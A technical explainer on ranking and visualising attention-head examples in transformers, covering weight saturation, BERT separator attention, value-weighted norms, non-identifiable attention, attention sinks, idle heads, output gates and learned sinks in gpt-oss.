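Some features of a top list come from the ranking method and not from the head. One cause is that a weight can't exceed 1. Let *m* be the score of the best key token minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The best token's weight is then

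$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

A margin *m* of 5 gives a weight of 0.993, and a margin of 10 gives 0.99995. Doubling the margin hardly changes the weight, so the top of the list fills with near-ties. Rounding turns many of them into exact ties. In half precision, a 16-bit number format often used to run models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9995, and any margin above roughly 8.3 gives a weight that rounds to exactly 1. The order then depends on how the program breaks ties. The sketch above keeps whichever tied texts come last in the corpus.

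The previous-token head produces a weight near 1 in almost any sentence, so its twenty top-ranked sentences are close to an arbitrary selection. A reader who expects them to share a subject may well find one by chance.

Calculating *m* directly from the scores recovers the differences lost to rounding but otherwise leaves the order unchanged. More commonly, researchers show a sample of texts instead of the highest-ranked ones. The HeadVis specification sorts texts into ten bands by their largest weight and samples from each band. The top band's sample is drawn from the near-ties, and the lower bands show what the head does when it attends less strongly. Researchers can also rank by a quantity with no upper limit, such as the value-weighted norm.

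Token position also distorts the ranking, because the first query token always attends to itself with a weight of 1 and every text would therefore tie in an unmasked search. In GPT-2, masking the first token as a key prevents this tie too. Under the HeadVis specification, users skip the first token both as a query and as a key, which also works for models without a causal mask.

The next few query tokens can attend to only a few key tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each key token a weight of 1/3 at the third query token and 1/1,000 at the thousandth. A slight preference near the start of a text can therefore produce a larger weight than a strong preference later on. Researchers can reduce this effect by ignoring the first several query tokens of each text.

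Ranking by the largest weight favours longer texts because they have more weights, and so more chances of a high maximum. A text of 1,000 tokens has over 1,200 times as many weights as one of 28 tokens. Vig and Belinkov's sentences varied in length, so their ranking probably favoured the longer ones. Cutting the corpus into pieces of equal length removes this bias, but some cuts will separate a token from the earlier one it would have attended to.

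Duplicates and near-duplicates can also crowd a list. Identical texts produce identical weights, so if one copy of a licence notice or a page footer ranks near the top, all the others do too. Twenty copies would fill a list of twenty and make the head look as if it did only one thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* prints short lists of top examples for learned directions in the output of an attention layer, and even these contain repeats. The list for a direction that responds to numbers in a sequence includes the same passage about the 16th-century papacy twice and two nearly identical lines about gun barrels.

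Duplicate passages in a corpus can affect every search that uses it. Lin and Chanin generated all their HeadVis data from one public collection, pile-uncopyrighted, so a passage that occurs many times there could crowd the example lists for heads in all 37 models. The usual remedy is to remove duplicates before the search, by comparing whole texts or looking for long runs of identical tokens. A program can also check each new entry against the list and keep only one example of any passage, which catches overlapping extracts from the same document that a comparison of whole texts would miss.

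## BERT's separator token: attention weight against the size of what is written

Masking the first token cleaned up Vig and Belinkov's lists because most of GPT-2 small's idle attention falls on that token. In BERT, idle attention falls on several tokens, including commas and full stops. Masking every comma would also hide the cases where a head's attention to a comma is meaningful. Ranking examples by how much a head writes, instead of by attention weight, avoids the need for a list of tokens to ignore.

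### Why BERT attends to its separators

BERT's input usually consists of two passages, with a special token at the start and a separator token after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the 144-head BERT-base model on 1,000 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators would together receive about 1/64 of it. In layers 6 to 10 (counting from 1), they received more than half. Heads in early layers often attended heavily to the start token, and heads in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

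At a separator, heads gave over 90% of their attention to that separator and the other one. This is evidence against the explanation that the separator holds a summary of its passage for other heads to use, because building that summary would require heads to attend from the separator to many words in the passage.

Clark and colleagues found a better clue in heads with a recognisable function, such as head 10 in layer 8, which attends from a direct object to its verb. It picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with at most 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. In this head, words that aren't nouns attend mostly to a separator. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for the head to do nothing where its function doesn't apply.

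If that is right, changing the attention to a separator should hardly affect BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues calculated the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates the effect of a very small change without actually changing the weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to separators were very small, as the hypothesis predicts.

The formula for a head's output shows what this gradient measures. If *L* is the loss and *y_i* the head's output at query token *i*, then

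$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = f(x_j) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

The gradient with respect to the attention weight is small if the transformed value *f(x_j)* is short, if the loss barely depends on the head's output at the attending token, or if *f(x_j)* is nearly perpendicular to the loss's gradient with respect to that output. Only the first would mean that the head writes little when it attends to a separator. The gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of large changes in attention. If a head moved half its attention from the separator to other tokens, their contributions might change the prediction a lot.

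### The length of a contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the transformed values directly. Their measure follows from the fact that a head's output is a sum with one term per key token. Removing the term for key token *j*, and leaving the others as they are, changes the output by exactly that term. An attention weight is never negative, so the length of the change is

$$\Big\| y_i - \sum_{m \ne j} \alpha_{i,m} f(x_m) \Big\| = \|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{i,j}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

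This is the value-weighted norm. If all of a head's transformed values had the same length, ranking by this norm would give the same order as ranking by weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the transformed values on 992 sequences from Clark and colleagues' data, averaging 122 tokens each. They divided the standard deviation of the lengths in each head by their mean, and this ratio averaged 0.22 across heads. A typical transformed value's length is therefore between 0.78 and 1.22 times its head's mean. Some heads vary much more, such as head 4 of layer 2, where the longest transformed value is about 13 times as long as the shortest.

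Most of this variation comes from the head's own matrices. The vectors entering a layer vary less in length, with an average spread of 0.12. In every head Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the value and output matrices stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

They then calculated the rank correlation between attention weight and the length of the transformed value. It was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero (−0.06) for all other tokens. Heavy attention to a separator therefore tends to go with a short transformed value, which largely cancels the effect of the weight. The value-weighted norms of the special tokens and punctuation were generally small, which supports the no-op hypothesis more directly than the gradients did.

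The correlation for separators combines all heads and layers, so it may mostly reflect differences between heads. On average, the heads that attend most to separators usually have short transformed values there, which fits this reading. The exact calculation is slightly uncertain because the main text compares the attention weight with the length of the transformed value, but an appendix describes the second quantity as the value-weighted norm.

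### How the ranking changes

Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.98 at one query token and a name a weight of 0.55 at another. The comma's transformed value has length 0.3 and the name's has length 2.4, so their value-weighted norms are 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.29 and 0.55 × 2.4 = 1.32. Ranking by weight puts the comma first, but the head writes more than four times as much from the name. The name would still have the larger value-weighted norm if its weight were only 0.13.

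Disagreements this large occur only when transformed values are unusually short or long. Among ordinary tokens, a spread of 0.22 in length matters little when one weight is 0.9 and another is 0.1. It matters at the top of a list, where the weights are nearly equal and a difference of a few per cent in length is enough to decide the order.

The value-weighted norm also tends to be larger for rare words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from the most to the least frequent in BERT's training data and averaged each token's results over all the heads. Frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of the transformed value but at only 0.06 with the attention weight. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Rare names may therefore appear at the top of a head's list because the head writes more from them, even if its function has nothing to do with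 names. A researcher can check for this by seeing whether the same names appear at the top of other heads' lists.

### A test with translated sentences

Word alignment can be used to check the two measures independently, because people have marked which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times from different random starting points. They combined the heads in each layer, then matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest value-weighted norm. They scored these matches against the human alignments by alignment error rate, where lower is better.

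At the step where the model produces an English word, the best layer had a word alignment error rate of 47.7% using attention weights and 41.4% using norms. At the step where the model takes that word as input to predict the next one, the rates were 29.8% and 25.0%. Two programs built for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

The norm did better mainly because the model often attended heavily to the end-of-sentence token, whose transformed value vector was short. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a choice of that token as no alignment, and noted that earlier studies had probably excluded it. Masking the token might therefore give some of the same improvement.

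The test also shows that a large norm doesn't make a layer informative about every question. The layer with the highest average value-weighted norm matched the best layer's error rate of 25.0% for the model's input word, but its error rate for the output word was 83.0%. The model's early layers tend to attend to the German counterpart of the input word, which is usually the wrong answer for the output word.

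### When contributions add up or cancel

The value-weighted norm measures the size of one key token's contribution, but the rest of the model receives only the sum of all the key tokens' contributions. This table uses invented numbers to compare three rankings for four query tokens of one head. Each transformed value has two entries, and tokens A and B include the comma and the name from the earlier example.

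| Query token | Weights and transformed values | Largest weight | Largest value-weighted norm | Head output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 on a comma (0.3, 0); 0.02 on a word (0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.55 on a name (0, 2.4); 0.45 on a comma (0.3, 0) | 0.55 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.5 on a word (3, 0); 0.5 on a word (−3, 0) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 on each of ten words (0, 2) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

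Each measure ranks a different token first. At C, the head makes the largest single contribution in the table, but an opposite contribution cancels it, so the head writes nothing. At D, no single contribution is large, but all ten point in the same direction and add up to the longest output vector.

D resembles a kind of head that Clark and colleagues found mostly in BERT's lower layers. These heads typically give no word more than 10% of their attention, so they write roughly an average of the passage. Ranking by weight would favour the rare places where such a head concentrates on one word. Ranking by head output norm can find query tokens where the average is large, though it doesn't identify the key tokens responsible. A viewer can then show the value-weighted norms at those query tokens.

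Models such as BERT and GPT-2 also add a bias when they compute values. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends. Kobayashi and colleagues included it in the transformed value. A program that leaves out the bias will miss this constant part of the output, and may report a long contribution vector for a separator when the bias would have cancelled most of it.

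### How much the output matters to the rest of the model

A large output vector has little effect if later layers don't read the directions it points in. Elhage and colleagues note that each head works with a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use separate parts and never interact. They also saw hints that some heads remove information that earlier layers added, which they do by writing its negative. The output norm doesn't distinguish these heads from ones that add new information, which is one reason to rank examples by their effect on the prediction instead.

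Even if later layers do read the output, its importance depends on the vector the model adds it to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the earlier analysis to the two steps that follow attention in BERT. The model first adds the outputs of all the heads to the token's existing vector, then applies layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number. If *y* is the sum before normalisation and *y_j* is one part of it, that part becomes

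$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

Here *m* is the mean of the entries, *s(y)* is the standard deviation of the whole sum, γ holds the learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The model also adds a constant vector at the end, which isn't part of any token's contribution. The same contribution shrinks by half if the standard deviation of the sum doubles. A contribution with the same number in every entry becomes zero, however large it is.

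Kobayashi and colleagues measured the combined effect with a mixing ratio, which compares how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens with how much comes from the token itself. The ratio is the length of the part from other tokens divided by the sum of the lengths of both parts. The table gives the average ratio for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type, as the calculation includes more steps.

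| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Value-weighted contributions | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the token's existing vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Also layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A token's existing vector dominates its new vector because it is much longer than what the heads add to it, even though almost all of the attention weight goes to other tokens. The heads add little partly because their value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that together these matrices reduce a random vector to about 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. Short transformed values also offset heavy attention weights, which shrinks the output further.

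The ratio varies widely between tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. In the middle and later layers, it is 19–30% for mask tokens, which stand in for words BERT is meant to predict, compared with 15–20% overall. This makes sense because a mask token has no useful word of its own to preserve.

The mixing ratio covers a whole layer, so it doesn't directly rank one head's examples. A researcher could adjust a head's output norm similarly, for instance by dividing it by the length of the residual stream at the query token. This adjustment matters most when comparing heads in different layers. The percentages don't apply to GPT-2, which normalises before each layer instead of after it, but the effect of adding a vector there still depends on the size of the vector it is added to.

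The adjustment can also change which words appear in a list. In BERT-base, frequent words have higher mixing ratios than rare ones, so context changes them more. Adjusting for the existing vector may therefore move common query words up the list. The link between frequency and mixing ratio was stronger in BERT-large but absent or reversed in smaller versions of BERT, so assuming it in an untested model would be risky.

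### Different weights, same output

A head's output doesn't determine its attention weights in long enough texts. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that infinitely many sets of weights can generally give the same output when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT).

For example, suppose a head's value vectors have just one entry, and three key tokens have transformed values of 0, 1 and 2.

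| Attention weights | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 1 |

Moving some weight from the middle token to the other two in equal shares never changes the output, so the rest of the model would behave identically in all three cases.

The proof for larger heads works by counting equations. The transformed values of the *n* available key tokens form the rows of a matrix *T*. Adding a vector of changes δ to the weights preserves the output if δ*T* = 0, and the weights still sum to 1 if the entries of δ sum to 0. In a head with 64-entry values, *T* has at most 64 independent columns, however wide the residual stream is. The two conditions so give at most 65 independent equations in *n* unknowns, which leaves at least *n* − 65 independent ways to change the weights. For a 128-token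 text in BERT, there are at least 63 such ways. In a model with a causal mask, *n* includes only the tokens up to and including the query token.

The new weights must also stay non-negative. The softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so small enough changes in any of these directions are allowed. How far the weights can move depends on the text. When one weight is almost 1, most others are too close to zero to fall much further. A large shift is then possible only if a mixture of other tokens' transformed values can closely reproduce the favoured token's. So the examples at the top of a weight ranking probably allow a narrower range of alternative weights than examples with spread-out attention.

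The head still computed one particular set of weights, so the result limits only what a researcher can infer about how those weights affect the model. The value-weighted norm has the same limitation, since the third token in the table contributes 0.5, 0.2 or 0.9 although the output never changes. Only the head output norm is the same in every row.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, a measure that removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on separators in the middle layers. Effective attention can include negative numbers, and for texts of fewer than 64 tokens it was identical to ordinary attention. The value-weighted norm differs from the raw weights at any length. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that effective attention removes only what cancels out and does not account for differences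 in size between the remaining contributions.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds to the definition the condition that the head's own calculation of weights could produce the alternative weights. This condition resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained model would use. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes "efficient" attention weights, which are also uniquely determined but remain a probability distribution.

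### What the viewers show

Similar names refer to different quantities in different attention viewers. The viewer in Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework paper shows a "value-weighted attention pattern", calculated from the value vectors before the output matrix transforms them.

Leaving out the output matrix can change the ranking. Suppose two value vectors both have length 1, but the output matrix stretches one to 3 and shrinks the other to 0.1. At equal attention weights, the viewer would show them as equal, although the head writes thirty times as much from the first. Multiplying the value matrix by an invertible matrix, and the output matrix by its inverse, can also change which value vectors are longest without changing the head's output. Using the transformed value, which includes the output matrix, avoids this problem. AMICI's viewer offers both versions and calls the one with the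 transformed value "info-weighted".

The *LM Transparency Tool*, by Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), shows two maps for each head the user selects. One shows the attention weights, and the other shows how much each key token contributes, through that head, to the output of the whole attention block. The contributions at a query token sum to the head's importance there, not to 1, so a head that attends heavily to a sink can have a bright attention map and an almost blank contribution map. The contributions come from an existing attribution method that does not rely on vector lengths alone, so they are not value-weighted norms.

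The tool shows which connections between tokens mattered most for a prediction, and the user then opens the heads responsible. Tufanov and colleagues argue that specialised heads are "dormant" on most text and are worth inspecting only where they matter. The tool has built-in support for GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, and its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The user supplies a text or picks one from a list, and the tool can show whether a head matters in that text. It doesn't search a corpus for the head's strongest examples.

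### Choosing a ranking

Attention weight is the right measure of where a head attends. To find out whether head 10 in layer 8 attends from objects to verbs, Clark and colleagues only needed to know which word received the most attention, not the size of what the head writes from the verb. They ignored the special tokens, although this made little difference to accuracy for most heads.

The value-weighted norm is better for studying what a head writes, provided that it uses the transformed value. It shows which key tokens contribute the most, and it gives a lower rank to separators and other tokens that receive attention but contribute little, without anyone having to list them in advance. The head output norm is useful for finding where a head is active at all, especially if the head spreads its attention widely.

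A researcher can also compare rankings of the token pairs in the same corpus by weight and by value-weighted norm. If a pair ranks near the top by weight but far down by norm, the attention is probably a default that adds little to the head's output. If a pair ranks much higher by norm than by weight, it may reveal something the head does that a weight ranking would miss, or the key token may be a rare word whose transformed value vector has a large norm.

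## Idle heads: what a list of strongest examples leaves out

Ranking by value-weighted norm keeps idle attention out of a head's top examples, but it also hides how often the head is idle. Twenty striking examples look the same whether the head behaves that way at half of all tokens or at one in ten thousand. In models with a causal mask, idle attention goes mainly to the first token, rather than to separators as in BERT. In GPT-2 small, the first token received 57% of all attention.

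### Why the first token receives idle attention

A head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token matches the query. If the scores are then about equal, the head outputs roughly the average of the transformed values of all tokens up to the query token, which can make the prediction worse. The head outputs almost nothing instead if one key token scores highly with almost every query and has a transformed value close to zero.

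The first token is suitable as an attention sink because the causal mask lets every query token attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its key and value don't depend on the rest of the text, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* points out. If all texts begin with the same marker, the model can learn one key and one value that work in all of them.

Replacing the softmax directly tests this explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when they computed each weight separately with a sigmoid, so that the weights didn't have to sum to one.

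In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which they knew when a head was needed. They generated text from 64 characters. Most characters depended only on the one before, which a model can learn without attention. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), however, the next character repeated the one before the trigger. The head of a one-layer model learned to attend to the preceding character at the triggers and to the start marker everywhere else. The start marker also ended up with the shortest transformed value vector.

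Guo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Attention shifts to the marker because its value does little harm, and the more attention it receives, the more training shrinks its value. They saw the same sequence during the training of OLMo-7B, an openly documented model. In layer 24, attention to the sinks rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, and their values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They measured this on a single input of two short sentences.

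In GPT-2, a learned query bias contributes to the sink. Each head adds the same bias vector to every query, which adds a term to each key token's attention score that doesn't depend on the query token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting these biases to zero greatly weakened the sink in GPT-2 small, on 300 extracts of prose, mathematics and code.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that idling helps the model as a whole. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors alike. The researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a text given to Gemma 7B, a Google model, and the change spread further through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the start marker. But removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. In their own small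 models, trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Their training experiments avoid that problem. Models of about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token contexts but many when trained on longer ones, though their losses were similar. This fits the argument, because longer contexts have more tokens to mix.

### How common sinks are

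*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* averaged each head's attention weight on the first token over all query tokens, then counted the heads above a threshold. Barbero and colleagues did the same.

| Model | Threshold | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% |
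| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% |

The first four rows come from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* and the rest from Barbero and colleagues. If attention were spread evenly over a 64-token text, the first token would receive an average weight of only 0.07, so passing even the lower threshold shows a strong preference for that token. The drop from 99% to 46% between two similar 8-billion-parameter models is mostly due to the stricter threshold.

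These sinks don't require meaningful text. On random tokens, 91% of Llama 3 8B's heads still passed the lower threshold. When the text was a single token repeated, none of Llama's heads passed, but 62% of GPT2-XL's did. Llama's way of encoding position depends only on the distance between tokens, so identical tokens get identical vectors and the first can't be distinguished from the rest. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its first token still differs from the others.

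Barbero and colleagues also examined a first-layer head of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector of any token and the apostrophe has the longest. The head's output is therefore large after an apostrophe and very small elsewhere.

### A head that is idle on Wikipedia

Some heads are idle on one kind of text and active on another. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends mainly to the sink on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the loss rose substantially on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

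A search restricted to Wikipedia, like Vig and Belinkov's, would still return twenty top examples for this head. They would show its strongest responses to prose, where it makes almost no difference, but not its use in code. A larger sample of Wikipedia wouldn't help much unless it included articles with code.

By contrast, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the share of heads with sinks barely varied across 17 kinds of text. Both findings can be true, because different heads may be idle on different kinds of text even if the number of idle heads stays the same. You therefore can't tell from an average over the whole model whether a corpus suits a particular head.

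### Finding idle heads by weight and by output

Heavy attention to the first token doesn't prove that a head is idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also requires a short value vector at the sink and a causal test. A head can also be idle without a first-token sink, for example by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for finding idle heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The scores used attention weights, value vectors or head outputs, and half of them also divided a head's result by the average for its layer. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers scored every head, set the outputs of those past a threshold to zero, and had the model answer. The removed heads could differ between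 questions.

The table shows how many heads they could remove, averaged across the models, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The last column uses whichever of the other eleven scores worked best for each model.

| Test | First-token weight | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 10.0% | 21.4% |
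| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The last column has an advantage because it reports the best of eleven scores, chosen after the results were known. A fairer comparison uses one score on each side. On MMLU, with three of the models, first-token weight allowed 2.6% of heads to be removed, and head output norm relative to the layer average allowed 8.6%. The relative norm ranked first among the twelve scores for eight of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. First-token weight still did better for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B.

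Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a head's output before the output matrix transforms it. Including the matrix changed the result from 8.6% to 8.3% in the three-model comparison. The matrix can change how individual examples rank, but here it made little difference to which heads were safe to remove.

First-token weight did worst on the OLMo-2 models. In the version trained to follow instructions, it marked 1.5% of heads as removable, compared with 19.5% for the best other score. One reason is that the sink isn't always the first token. OLMo-2 7B and Llama 2 7B often divide idle attention between two tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to put it on the second. A search that masks only the first token would fill these models' lists with idle cases.

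Text length also affects the two measures differently. The MMLU prompts were about 3,000 tokens long, and in a longer text, attention can spread over more tokens besides the first. Marking 15% of heads as idle in the instruction-trained OLMo-2 model required a first-token weight cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. The cut-off for relative output norm stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests.

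These results also show that sink measurements can overstate how many heads are idle. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove at most 17% of heads without losing more than 1% on MMLU. The two figures come from different texts, so they aren't directly comparable. But a head with an average weight of 0.8 on the sink may attend elsewhere at one token in five, and its output at those tokens may be essential.

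The ablation has limits too. MMLU measures only the answer chosen at the end of the prompt, so a removed head might still help predict ordinary text. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant vector it writes while idle. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as nearly the same at every query token, like a fixed bias. Replacing the head's output with its average would keep this constant part and test only the part that varies with the text.

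### What twenty examples can show

A head that is active overall can still be idle at most of its query tokens. Consider an invented head on a corpus of 10 million query tokens:

- It is idle at 9,000,000, giving almost all its attention to the sink.
- It does A at 999,000, with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 on the relevant key token.
- It does B at 1,000, with weights above 0.95.

B makes up 0.1% of the active cases. Suppose that the sink's weight exceeds 0.999 at many of the idle tokens, and that no B weight is that high. Suppose also that the transformed values have length 0.05 at the sink, 2 at the key tokens for A and 1 at those for B. Different ways of choosing twenty examples then give these results:

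| Choice of examples | Idle | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, sink included | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest weight, sink masked | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Largest value-weighted norm | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Random query tokens (expected, rounded) | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Masking the sink turns a useless list into a misleading one. All twenty examples show B, and the first example of A is at rank 1,001, so a reader would probably describe the head as doing B. New texts containing B would confirm that description, and an ablation on those texts might show that the head matters there. Neither check would reveal A, because both use texts chosen for containing B.

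Ranking by the value-weighted norm makes the opposite error. A's contributions reach 1.4 and B's can't exceed 1, so A fills the list and B is left out. This list describes the head better, since A accounts for 99.9% of the active cases, but the result depends on the lengths chosen for the example. If B's values also had length 2, B would take all twenty places.

Random sampling doesn't have this bias, but the reader spends most of their time on idle tokens. Twenty random tokens have a 12% chance of including no A, and only a 0.2% chance of including a B. For a 95% chance of finding at least one B, a researcher would need to draw about 30,000 query tokens, or about 3,000 if a program first removed the idle ones.

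### Sampling in bands and at random

To see more of the range, a program can divide the cases into bands by weight and sample from each. Suppose it ignores the sink, takes the largest remaining weight at each query token, and uses ten bands of equal width from 0 to 1. If the idle tokens all fall below 0.1, six bands contain cases. Two examples from each would cover everything the head does, with two idle cases, eight of A and two of B.

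The proportions are still wrong, because B supplies one example in six but occurs at one query token in 10,000. A viewer can correct this by showing the number of cases in each band beside the examples.

Bands with equal numbers of cases would work much worse. Each of ten such bands would hold a million query tokens, so nine would contain only idle cases and the top one would contain all of A and B. Two examples from that band would include a B only 0.2% of the time.

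The result also depends on whether the program sorts query tokens or, as in the HeadVis specification, whole texts. Suppose the 10 million query tokens come from 10,000 texts of equal length, with A and B scattered evenly among them. Each text then has about 100 cases of A, and the strongest almost always has a weight between 0.6 and 0.7. About 950 texts contain a B and go into the top band. Nearly all the others share one band, so no text represents the idle tokens or the weaker cases of A. Readers can still find these by inspecting other tokens in the displayed texts, but without guidance from the viewer.

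A random sample also provides an estimate of how often the head does each thing, though twenty tokens give only a rough one. If the head is idle on 18 of them, the true share of idle tokens could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A program can narrow the uncertainty to about two percentage points either way by measuring the head's output norm at 1,000 random tokens and counting those below a chosen cut-off. Nobody has to read all 1,000 examples, though someone should check a few near the cut-off.

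Together, the top examples, the bands and a random sample would reveal all three parts of this head's behaviour. They could still miss a rare behaviour whose weights overlap with a common one's. If the head also did C at 500 tokens with weights from 0.4 to 0.5, about 250,000 cases of A would share its band, and two examples from that band would include a case of C only 0.4% of the time. Also banding by value-weighted norm would help if the value vectors for C were unusually long or short. No sampling scheme can reveal a behaviour that the corpus never triggers, such as a response to code in a collection of ordinary prose.

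### Gates that let a head switch itself off

Some newer models give a head another way to do nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the query token. The model applies the gate after the head sums the weighted values and before the output matrix. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing at that query token, wherever it attends.

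They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured the average share of attention on the first token.

| Gate | First-token share |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| One for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One for each head | 7.3% |
| Shared between heads | 30.1% |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

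The pattern is strong evidence that heads use sinks to stay idle. The sink nearly disappears only when each head can close its own gate at a particular query token. A gate on the values can't do this, because it changes a key token's value for every query token that attends to it. A gate that never goes below 0.5 can at most halve the output, and the model with that gate kept almost its full sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly reports that input-dependent gates for each head remove sinks, while fixed gates leave them in place.

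In a gated model, attention weights still sum to 1, but a large weight no longer implies that the head writes anything. With one gate *g_i* per head, the length of a key token's contribution becomes

$$g_i\,\alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Suppose a head gives a name a weight of 0.9 at two query tokens, and the name's transformed value has length 2. If the gate is 0.8 at one query token and 0.02 at the other, the name's contributions have lengths 1.44 and 0.036. A plain attention viewer would draw the same line for both. Masking the first token of the sequence wouldn't remove the nearly closed case from a ranking by weight, because the attention there falls on the name.

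Gates on individual entries complicate the value-weighted norm further, because the program has to apply them to the key token's value before multiplying by the output matrix. Two query tokens that give "dog" the same weight may then receive contributions that differ in direction as well as length, which can't happen in an ordinary head. Qiu and colleagues found an average gate of 0.116 for this kind of gating, so leaving the gates out would greatly overstate the output of most heads.

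*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that developers have since put such gates into production models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out, however, that the detailed measurements come from a 15-billion-parameter model and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so larger models with longer contexts may behave differently.

### Learned sinks in gpt-oss

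OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models let a head give part of its attention to nothing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax. If *s* stands for the scores and *b* for this bias before exponentiation, the attention weight is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1, and the rest of the weight contributes nothing to the output. *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that the model doesn't rescale the real tokens' weights to sum to 1.

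For example, an ordinary softmax would turn scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three key tokens into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a bias of *b* = 4, the weights are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and 83% of the attention goes to no token. A viewer that rescales each row to sum to 1 would turn the 0.11 back into 0.67 and make an idle head look active. Recomputing the weights from saved queries and keys without the bias causes the same error. Showing the missing share as an extra column would make idle tokens easy to recognise.

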